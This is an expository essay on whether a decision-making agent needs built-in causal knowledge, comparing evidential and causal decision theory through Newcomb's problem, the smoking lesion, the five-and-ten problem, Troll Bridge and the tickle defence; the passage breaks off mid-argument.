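# Whether an agent can assess means-end links without built-in causal knowledge

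## What does an agent need in order to judge that a means leads to an end?

Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, assumes that the agent can tell whether an action it has not taken would serve its ends. A means-end link is the relation between an action and an outcome that makes it sensible to take the action for the sake of the outcome. An agent that could not recognise such links could not act on its preferences. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what must be built into an agent before it can recognise them, and in particular about whether it needs knowledge of cause and effect from the start.

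In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), the computer scientist Gary Drescher describes about the simplest agent that faces this task. It lives in a simulated world, between tasty fruit and a cliff. It first lists its possible actions, which are moving towards the fruit and moving towards the cliff. It then works out what would happen if it took each action, here a meal or a fall. Finally, it ranks these results by its preferences and takes the action whose result ranks highest. A mechanism that selects actions this way is a choice machine.

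The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who borrowed the phrase from Drescher, explained it to the magazine Reason by contrast with a "situation-action machine", which follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A" without knowing the reasons for them. A situation-action machine between the fruit and the cliff could move towards the fruit every time. It would need no view about means and ends, because a programmer would have formed that view in advance, or natural selection would have removed the machines with the wrong rule.

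Listing, ranking and acting raise few puzzles in principle. Working out what would be the case if the agent took each action is much harder, because the agent needs an answer for every listed action but will take at most one. Drescher calls the relation it has to grasp the "would be-if" relation. He mentions formal accounts of it by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, doubts that either is necessarily the right one for making choices, and admits that he has no formal theory of his own.

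Drescher rejects the old worry that deliberation is pointless if the agent's move is already settled, as it is in a simulated world whose program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next. He argues that choosing is a kind of computation, and that a computation still takes place when its result is predetermined, just as adding up a column of figures does. In *Good and Real*, a review of Drescher's book of the same name, Clark (2006) quotes a similar comparison with a motor, which exerts force whether or not physics settled its motion beforehand. The agent stays off the cliff because it worked out what would happen if it went that way. A fatalist agent, convinced that nothing it does matters, would have no reason to avoid the edge, so a designer who wanted agents to reach their goals would not build one.

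Drescher claims that inalterable events can still be worth acting for. One reader who commented on the talk thought Drescher conceded too much by calling them "inalterable". The reader argued that although the agent cannot do otherwise given the laws and the earlier state of the world, it does not follow that doing otherwise is impossible in itself, and what happens still depends on the choice. The reader agreed that the main argument survives this correction. Dennett makes a related point in Times Higher Education's *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells*. He says that "inevitable" means unavoidable, and that agents in a predictable world can see trouble coming and avoid it.

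The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an everyday example of the fatalist's error. A student reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores the possibility that studying affects whether he passes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a similar case with numbers. A student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. This answer depends on her estimates of 90% and 20%, which she must have got from somewhere.

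### Three things a designer might build in

"Built-in" here means present in the agent's design before any learning or reflection. At least three things could be built in, and arguments about whether agents need "causal knowledge" often conflate them.

A designer could give an agent particular causal facts, such as that stepping over an edge makes you fall or that eating fruit relieves hunger. An agent with these facts can choose well from its first day, but it has no way to judge actions that the facts don't cover.

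The designer could supply assumptions that let the agent learn facts, instead of the facts themselves. For example, the agent could assume that causes come before their effects, or that an action that had a certain result yesterday will tend to have it today in the same conditions. These assumptions are not specific to cliffs or fruit, which the agent learns about by watching and trying things.

The designer could also supply a criterion, a rule for deciding whether a means-end link holds. Facts alone do not provide this rule, though they may seem to. An agent that knew everything about its world, including which events go together and which cause others, would still have to settle which of these relations gives it a reason to act. If it waited to use any criterion until it had justified one, it would risk a regress in which each criterion needs another to justify it.

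An agent might therefore manage with no built-in causal facts and only thin assumptions for learning them, yet be unable to begin without a built-in criterion. Reason's *Freedom Evolves*, a review of Dennett's book, describes his view that natural selection gives amoebas and birds a more or less fixed repertoire of responses, while in humans it hardwires the capacity to reason and leaves the reasons open. "The capacity to reason" is vague because it covers both the assumptions for learning and the criterion, and an agent could have one without the other.

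### Evidential and causal expected utility

The two dominant criteria in the literature both start from expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes (numbers for how much the agent wants them), each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent takes the action. The criteria differ over what "probability if the agent takes the action" means.

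Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*, the evidential expected utility is

EEU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the outcomes, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*, provided the latter is not zero. An evidential link holds when the action makes the outcome more probable in this sense.

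Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with the probability of the outcome when something sets the action from outside:

CEU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

A causal link holds when the action brings the outcome about. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco distinguishes learning that you have done something from bringing it about. Learning that I own a Rolex gives me good evidence that I am rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes me poorer by the price of the watch.

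The "do" notation comes from Pearl, and it operates on a causal graph. The graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, based on the variables with arrows into it. Surgery on the graph means setting one variable to a chosen value and cutting the arrows into it. The agent then follows the arrows out of that variable and recalculates every variable they reach, while the others keep the probabilities they had.

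Another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves a coin with an unknown bias. One arrow runs from the bias to the first toss and another from the bias to the second, with none between the tosses. If the first toss comes up heads, that is some evidence of a bias towards heads, so heads on the second toss becomes more probable. If someone instead places the coin heads up, this removes the arrow from the bias to the first result. The face of the coin then carries no information about the bias, so the probability of heads on the next toss doesn't change.

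Pearl's graphs are only one way to state the causal theory. Lewis used "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. His formula weights the utility of an action under each hypothesis by the agent's probability for that hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the various versions recommend the same actions where their background assumptions hold. Lewis's version makes it easier to see that a causal agent need not have its causal facts settled in advance. It can spread its probability over rival hypotheses about what depends on what, provided it can frame those hypotheses.

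An evidential agent seems to need less than a causal one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the evidential agent a probability distribution over events, and the causal agent the same distribution plus a graph of what causes what. They treat how an agent could construct that graph from observation and experiment as a separate question, and refer readers to Pearl. Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts needing less as an advantage of the evidential theory, because probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence.

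The two criteria agree whenever everything that correlates with the action does so because the action causes it, as with studying and passing. They can disagree when the correlation has some other source, and these cases are the main reason for an agent to keep the graph.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

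| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential agent asks how probable a full box is given each action. Given that it takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99. Given that it takes two, the probability is 0.01. With utility proportional to money, the values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
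- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The causal agent starts from a graph in which its own disposition influences both its action and the prediction, and the prediction fixes what is in the box. Surgery on the action cuts the arrow from the disposition, so the box is full with the same probability whichever action the agent supposes. Call that probability *p*:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
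- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*, so the causal agent does not need to estimate *p*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents the two calculations as different operations on a single graph of the problem. The two agents can therefore agree on how the money got into the box and still disagree about what to do. More causal facts would not resolve this, because the agents disagree about the criterion for choosing.

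They disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) gives the evidential values for a predictor with any accuracy R as R × $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two. Taking one box has the higher value when R exceeds 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal argues for taking both in any version that people could actually stage, but thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do at 0.6 and that many would still take one.

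The agent must also use probabilities that reflect everything it knows. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows this and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so the evidential calculation also favours taking both. In a real Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice must still give it evidence about the box after it has accounted for everything else it knows.

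After 57 years, as Neal notes, philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Those who take one box argue that most people who did so in the past left with a million, while most who took both left with a thousand. Those who take both reply with a thought experiment that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so you know her advice without hearing it. They compare the past results to air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Both arguments have force, and neither contains an arithmetic mistake.

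### The smoking lesion

In the second case, most people have the opposite intuition. When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. The idea was false, but decision theorists still use it as a thought experiment. They call it the smoking lesion because the common cause in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's version is a lesion in the arteries, though the example works equally well with a gene.

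Suppose 20% of people carry the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.2. Whether or not they smoke, carriers get cancer with probability 0.5 and everyone else with probability 0.05. In a population of 1,000, that gives the following numbers.

| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 carriers | 180 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
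| 800 others | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Total | 340 | 98 | 660 | 42 |

The probability of cancer is 98/340 (about 0.29) given smoking and 42/660 (about 0.06) given not smoking. Smoking looks several times as dangerous as abstaining to an agent that knows only these two conditional probabilities.

The causal graph has an arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, but none between smoking and cancer. Surgery on smoking removes the arrow from the gene to smoking. If all 1,000 people are made to smoke, there are still 200 carriers, of whom 100 get cancer, and 800 others, of whom 40 do. The total is also 140 if they are all made to abstain, so the probability of cancer is 0.14 under surgery on either choice.

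A decision also requires utilities. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets cancer at −100 and the pleasure of smoking at +5. With these values, the evidential agent abstains, because its expected utility is about −24 for smoking and −6 for abstaining. The causal agent smokes, because its expected utility is −9 for smoking and −14 for abstaining.

The evidential agent's result looks odd because the agent gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news about its genes, which are the same either way. Its calculation would be the same if smoking did cause cancer at these rates, since the two conditional probabilities would not change. Only the placement of the causal arrows distinguishes the case where smoking is harmless from the case where it is deadly. The causal agent has this information, and the evidential agent was supposed to do without it. Defenders of the evidential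 theory dispute that a reflective smoker's own probabilities would look like this, so the case as it stands does not refute the theory. But they still have to explain how the agent's evidence would screen out the gene.

Yudkowsky and Soares measure the two criteria by how much an agent using each one can expect to gain on average. By that measure, the evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem and the causal agent in the smoking lesion, so the best performer would take one box and also smoke. Causal decision theorists reject the measure in Newcomb's problem, which they think rewards irrationality. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent can consistently give both answers, because in each case the large stake depends on something the agent's act cannot affect, and the agent then decides whether to take a small sure gain.

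Drescher offers a third candidate, the subjunctive link, which exists when the outcome would be the case if the agent took the action, whether or not the action causes it. He argues that taking one box is linked to the million dollars in this way, though he agrees that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

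## Can an agent simply infer what follows from its taking an action?

The least demanding design gives an agent some facts about the world and itself, rules for inferring more, and preferences. To assess an action, the agent supposes that it takes the action and infers what else must then be true. It takes the action that leads to the facts it likes best. The design contains no causal graph and no separate account of means and ends, because the agent is supposed to derive the consequences by logic.

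Drescher described this design and pointed out that without some further constraint it often leads to contradiction. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, discusses his example. An agent can choose among actions A1 to An, where action Ai is worth i. It considers A7 first and correctly values it at 7. Then it turns to A6 and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I choose A6.
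2. I always choose an action of the highest available value.
3. A7 is worth 7.
4. Therefore A6 is worth at least 7.

A6 is worth 6, yet every step in the reasoning is correct. The agent maximises value, A7 is worth 7, and a maximiser would choose A6 over A7 only if A6 were worth at least as much.

The trouble comes from what the agent held fixed. "I choose A6", "I maximise value", "A7 is worth 7" and "A6 is worth 6" cannot all be true, so an agent that supposes it chooses A6 must drop one of the other three. This agent kept its belief that it maximises value and let the value of A6 change. To find out what A6 would bring, it needed to hold the values fixed and drop that belief instead. Logic shows that the four statements conflict, but it doesn't determine which one to give up. Drescher offered the example to show that the meaning of "if" depends on what is held fixed.

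Yudkowsky illustrates two of those meanings with the Kennedy assassination. If a reliable source tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you should conclude that someone else did. It doesn't follow that someone else would have shot him if Oswald had not. Similarly, an agent with amnesia that learns it chose A6 yesterday should conclude that A6 looked best at the time, but an agent that is still deciding would be wrong to make that inference.

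One reader of the exchange suggested relevance logic, a family of logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. That would stop the agent from inferring that A6 is worth a thousand. But the step to "at least 7" uses all of its premises, so relevance logic would probably not block it.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in Drescher's example can at least notice the contradiction, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that makes a similar error, acts on it, and never encounters a contradiction. This agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

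The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though taking the 10 pays more.

The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, about some statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

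□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising because "if P has a proof then P is true" sounds like a harmless remark that proofs are reliable. The argument for the theorem uses a self-referential statement L, defined as "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove that L is provable, and from this and L it can prove P. By assumption, if P has a proof then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is L. The system has therefore proved L, so L is provable, and P follows.

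For the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". The agent's system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search will find a proof of this kind, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the 10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if I take the 10 I get 0" is true as well.
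4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

The agent finds the proof that if it takes the 10, it gets nothing, so it takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent can prove this only because it will reject the 10. More thinking doesn't help, because every statement the agent has proved is true.

They concede that this program is slightly rigged, because a proof can only lead it to take the 5. An agent that accepted any proof about its payoffs and looked at short ones first would take the 10 here, since the non-spurious proof is very short. But a spurious proof can be short too. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives its proof from a separate program and checks it before acting. Action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. The separate program looks only for a proof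 that action 1 is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds one. The agent checks the proof, finds no error, and takes the 5.

cousin_it then adds a long calculation to the branch of the world's program that pays 10. The honest proof has to follow the calculation and becomes longer, while the spurious one can ignore it and stays about the same length. A designer who sensibly tells the agent to begin with short proofs could therefore produce this failure by accident.

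People seem able to choose by inferring what follows from each action. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows she will take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd but harmless, since she takes the $10 anyway. The formal agent's absurd prediction is harmful because it is about the better option.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

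An agent that works with conditional probabilities doesn't need to prove anything about its payoffs, but the evidential formula gives no value for an action the agent is certain it won't take. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, then P(takes the 10) = 0, and the probability of any outcome given that it takes the 10 is 0/0.

In 2013, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented a way to assign probabilities to the sentences of a logical language, including sentences about those same probabilities. The assignment is coherent, which means it respects the logical relations between sentences. It also satisfies a reflection principle, which gives a system access to its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Drescher, in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, welcomed the result but argued that an agent could meet these conditions and still go wrong.

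His example is a five-and-ten problem in which the reward depends on a self-referential sentence G. Suppose G reads "the probability of G is below 0.1". If the probability were lower than 0.1, the system could determine that G is true and would have to give it probability 1. If it were higher, the system could determine that G is false and would have to give it probability 0. So G gets exactly 0.1. Suppose also that one action pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while the other always pays $5. The risky action is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, so the agent should take it.

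The agent, however, uses the probability of G given that it takes the risky action. If the agent is practically certain that it won't take that action, the conditions barely constrain this probability. A permissible assignment can set it above 0.5, which makes the risky action look worth less than $5. The agent then takes the safe $5, so its certainty turns out to be justified. Drescher concluded that coherence and reflection together aren't enough to pick out probabilities that an agent can safely use for decisions.

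A reply to him reported similar trouble and traced it to the weakness of the reflection principle, which need not hold conditional on an action that the agent doesn't take. Strengthening the principle is difficult because the agent would have to coherently imagine a world where it knows its own probabilities and takes the action even though, by its own calculation, the action isn't the best one. A maximiser wouldn't take the action in that world, so the contradiction from the A6 example returns.

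### Hiding the agent from itself

If self-knowledge causes the trouble, a designer could withhold it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's article, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), said that his agent isn't programmed to think that A6 must be worth 7. The agent values A6 by taking a program that represents the world, replacing itself in that program with the instruction "return A6", and calculating the result. Yudkowsky accepted that this works for an agent that can run everything outside itself as a separate program. But a physical computer is part of its world, and even its transistors exert a slight gravitational pull that depends on calculations the agent hasn't finished.

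A reader of cousin_it proposed a similar repair, withholding the agent's source code from it and treating its output as an unknown quantity. cousin_it objected that the agent seems to need its code to recognise which statements concern its own action. The reader answered that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, already says that the predictor predicts "you". That is true, but it means that whoever wrote the problem has marked where the agent's choice matters. The repair works by giving the agent a boundary between itself and the world that it has no means of finding for itself. The agent may not stay ignorant, either, since it could learn from its past choices that it maximises.

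### The chicken rule and Troll Bridge

The chicken rule lets the agent know its own program but prevents it from proving what it will do. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, if the agent's formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes that action. If no such proof exists, it looks for a proof of what each action yields and takes the best one. The oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a proof exists. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes the same kind of agent and includes an oracle so that the search cannot run forever.

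In the five-and-ten problem, the system can easily prove that taking the 10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the 10 pays 0, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system doesn't prove falsehoods, so the spurious proof cannot exist.

This gives the agent an odd disposition to do something solely because it has proved that it won't. Vladimir Nesov defends the disposition in the discussion under *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018). He argues that an agent in the middle of its reasoning doesn't know whether the situation it is considering is real, and that by resolving to act against the prediction it ensures that the situation never arises. In the same discussion, Garrabrant points out that the rule assumes a system that draws every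 conclusion available to it. A less thorough system might fail to prove "I take 5" but prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the spurious argument could then still succeed.

Troll Bridge, which comes from Sam Eisenstat, is the harder case. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay where it is and gain 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up, for a loss of 10, if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. Suppose the agent is certain of everything it can prove and follows a chicken rule for probabilities: if it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays put in a tie. The troll treats crossing because of the chicken rule as stupid. The agent can reason as follows:

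1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross.
2. Given the proof, I am certain that crossing is worse than staying, so I didn't cross because it looked better. The chicken rule must have made me do it.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

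The agent doesn't cross the bridge, even though it would have held. It would stay off even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version without the troll. One action yields 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5. An agent that refuses the first action because it has "proved" that taking it would yield 0 reasons as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

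Perhaps the agent is right to expect the worst if it crosses, since it would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong. This defence looks weak, because a chess player who reasoned the same way could reject a good move on the grounds that only a lunatic would play it and a lunatic would lose the rest of the game. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it mad. Still, Troll Bridge is contrived enough that some people may prefer to accept failure there and keep the chicken rule.

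### Random actions

Another way to keep an agent from being certain of its choice is to make the choice slightly random, but uncertainty alone is not enough for it to assess the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be insane at the time. If this is why it goes left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

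The agent does better if it actually takes each action occasionally, with a small probability epsilon, and observes the result. This is called epsilon-exploration. Over many similar rounds, an exploring agent can learn that the $10 bill pays $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and ignore them. Some experiments also can't be repeated, as Garrabrant notes in the 2018 discussion, since an agent that shuts itself off learns nothing more.

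A commenter there suggested giving the agent an infinitely small chance of exploring, so that it never explores but its conditional probabilities remain well defined. Garrabrant replied that the designer would then be giving the agent a source of randomness along with a promise that it affects nothing else in the world. Conditioning on such a source is much the same as changing the action from outside, so the designer has built in a causal link.

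The promise can also be false. Garrabrant imagines a twin with the same program and a checker that pays both agents nothing if their choices differ. If the agent can prove that the twin takes the 5, it again has a spurious proof that the 10 is worthless. The commenter answered that the twin has its own random source, so no such proof exists. This answer works for the example, but it requires a further assumption about the twin.

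An agent that explores by acting at random may still draw the wrong conclusion about an action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. A random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might forgive it as a one-off, but a settled policy of stealing would lose the applicant the job. The agent needs to know what happens if it steals because it has decided to, and random thefts don't test that. The same problem arises in Troll Bridge if the troll also counts random crossings as stupid. An exploring agent that reasons about proofs may then cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, until it finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing.

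### Surgery on the agent's output

Yudkowsky proposes that the agent perform surgery on its own output when it supposes each action. The agent then infers nothing about why it would have chosen A6, and it calculates a value of 6 for A6. In the five-and-ten problem, the world's program takes an output of 10 and returns 10, whatever the agent may have proved about itself.

Surgery also gives a sensible answer at Troll Bridge, at least in the version where the troll blows up the bridge only if arithmetic is inconsistent. If no arrow runs from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, supposing that the agent crosses leaves the probability of inconsistency, *q*, unchanged. Crossing is then worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 − 20*q*, so the agent should cross if *q* is below one half.

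This repair is the most successful, but it also requires the most built-in knowledge. Somebody or something has to draw the agent's causal graph, and Yudkowsky admits that guessing an unknown causal network is extremely difficult. The arrows that matter at Troll Bridge are harder still, because they connect the agent's choice to facts of mathematics. In an exchange with Drescher, Yudkowsky noted that an earthquake sets off an alarm and not the reverse, whereas classical logic has no such direction, since "if not A then B" and "if not B then A" are equivalent. The agent therefore can't work out where to put these arrows from proofs alone. It also needs to know where to cut the graph. An agent that cuts at its physical act takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while one that follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory cuts at the output of the computation behind the act and takes one box.

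## Can evidence do the work of causal knowledge?

Surgery lets an agent ignore its own reasons for acting, but somebody has to supply the causal graph. Defenders of the evidential theory think an agent can do without one. They argue that if it considers everything it knows, including about itself, its ordinary conditional probabilities will already pick out the actions that work. On this view, the agent in the smoking lesion problem goes wrong because it relies on statistics about smokers in general and ignores what it can tell about its own case.

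### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known version of this argument, the "tickle defence", in 1982. A gene that leads people to smoke presumably does so by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and they can feel whether they have it. Once an agent knows whether it has the craving, it learns nothing more about its genes from lighting a cigarette.

To see the calculation, suppose that in the example where 20% of people carry the gene, every carrier also has a craving, as does one in eight non-carriers. People with the craving smoke with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.1, whether or not they carry the gene. Carriers then smoke with probability 0.9 and non-carriers with probability 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2, as before. The risk of cancer is still 0.5 for carriers and 0.05 for non-carriers. In a population of 10,000, this gives the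 following numbers.

| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 with the craving | 2,700 | 945 | 300 | 105 |
| 7,000 without it | 700 | 35 | 6,300 | 315 |
| Total | 3,400 | 980 | 6,600 | 420 |

The bottom row gives the same rates as before, 29% for smokers and 6% for non-smokers. But the rate is 35% among people with the craving and 5% among people without it, whether or not they smoke. The craving "screens off" smoking from cancer, meaning the two become independent once the agent knows whether it has the craving.

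If cancer has a value of −100 and the pleasure of smoking +5, an agent with the craving expects 5 − 35 = −30 from smoking and −35 from abstaining. An agent without the craving expects 0 from smoking and −5 from abstaining. The evidential agent therefore smokes in both cases, by the same margin of 5 that surgery gives, without being told what causes what. Discovering the craving is bad news, since it raises the agent's risk of cancer from 14% to 35%, but the agent already has this news when it chooses and can't undo it by abstaining. Lewis's complaint that the evidential theory endorses a "useless policy of managing the news", which *Egan and Agents* quotes, therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

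The defence requires the agent to condition on the right facts, which may seem to require causal knowledge. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, says that from a causal theorist's point of view its defenders are in effect holding fixed the confounders, the common causes behind a misleading correlation. If the agent held the wrong fact fixed, it could misjudge the effects of its act. For example, if smoking did cause cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, an agent that held the amount of tar fixed would conclude that smoking was harmless. The evidential agent avoids this mistake because it conditions on what it knows when it chooses. It knows about its craving but not yet how much tar the next cigarettes will leave, so it can treat the two differently without labelling either a cause or an effect.

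### Where the defence fails

The agent must know whether it has the craving. In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes discusses an objection from Skyrms and Lewis that people may not recognise their own motives or what those motives indicate. An agent with no idea whether it craves a cigarette can use only the bottom row of the table, so it abstains. Fernandes, who needs a version of the defence for her own theory of causation, replies that a motive can be part of someone's evidence even if they haven't noticed it, as long as it is accessible to them. This may be a fair standard for judging someone's choice, but it doesn't help them make it. A designer would have to give the agent working access to its own motives.

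The craving must also account for the whole correlation between the gene and smoking. Suppose the gene weakens the will too, so that carriers who feel the craving smoke with probability 0.95 and non-carriers who feel it smoke with probability 0.5. Among people with the craving, the risk of cancer is then about 41% for smokers and 12.5% for non-smokers. An agent that knows it has the craving expects about −36 from smoking and −12.5 from abstaining, so it abstains, although smoking is still harmless. To choose correctly, it would also need to know about its weak will.

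In Newcomb's problem, introspection can't remove the correlation between the choice and the prediction, because the predictor forecasts the choice itself, whatever the agent feels beforehand. The tickle defence therefore doesn't change the evidential agent's decision to take one box. Many defenders of evidential decision theory are happy with that result because they think taking one box is right.

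Too much self-knowledge is also a problem. If the agent knows all its motives, and they determine what it does, it can work out its choice in advance. The evidential formula then assigns no value to the other actions, as happened with the $10 bill. The defence works only if the agent knows itself well enough to screen off the gene but not well enough to predict its decision. Fernandes thinks people usually meet this standard, because they can reflect on a desire and decide against it. A machine that can read its own program may know itself too well to meet it.

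*Egan and Agents* proposes a repair for agents that lack the necessary self-knowledge. In its example, from the philosopher Huw Price, Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate is harmless. Coco should suppose first that he is in this state, and then that he isn't. In either case, one of his two options would mislead him about whether he is in the state. If he is, for example, imagining that he abstains would suggest that he isn't. When the evidence is bound to mislead in this way, he should give the state the same probability whether he eats or abstains. He should then eat the chocolate. But he may apply this test only to features that he knows are causally independent of his choice, so the repair requires the causal knowledge that the evidential theory was supposed to avoid.

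### Ahmed's general case

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended the evidential theory at length. He argues that in realistic medical examples, a common cause will not mislead an agent that uses all its evidence. Where the evidential and causal theories really disagree, he argues that the evidential recommendation is better and that causal beliefs therefore have no separate role in choice.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Ahmed's examples support the evidential theory but thinks that Newcomb cases support the causal one. Kment therefore proposes a new account. On this account, an option's value depends on how probable a good outcome is at possible worlds where the agent takes that option and everything the decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is. An agent following this account still needs causal beliefs to tell which facts its decision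 leaves unaffected. Some of Ahmed's strongest examples involve determinism, where it is least clear which facts those are.

The philosopher Andy Egan devised a simpler case against the causal theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose he values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and the present situation at 0, and gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath now but a 90% chance if he presses. The causal agent uses the 1% and gets 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so it presses. The evidential agent uses the 90% and gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, so it doesn't.

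Most people side with the evidential agent here. *Egan and Agents* argues that the causal agent is now the one ignoring evidence, because it disregards what pressing would reveal about its chance of survival. But the example supports the evidential theory less than it seems to. If Paul could observe his own murderous urges before choosing, both agents would start from the same probability and agree, as they do in the smoker's case. Ahmed himself has disputed Egan's argument against the causal theory.

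### Conditioning on the inputs to a decision

Paul Christiano, in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, generalises the point about the craving. He imagines a causal graph that contains everything relevant to a decision X and an outcome Y, including the agent and the computation it uses to decide. Z stands for all the inputs to the decision, such as the agent's observations and its policy for choosing.

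A correlation between X and Y can run forwards along the arrows out of X. It can also run backwards up an arrow into X and reach Y from there, as the correlation between smoking and cancer does when it passes through the gene. Every backward route goes through Z, so knowing Z blocks all of them and leaves only the forward ones. It follows that

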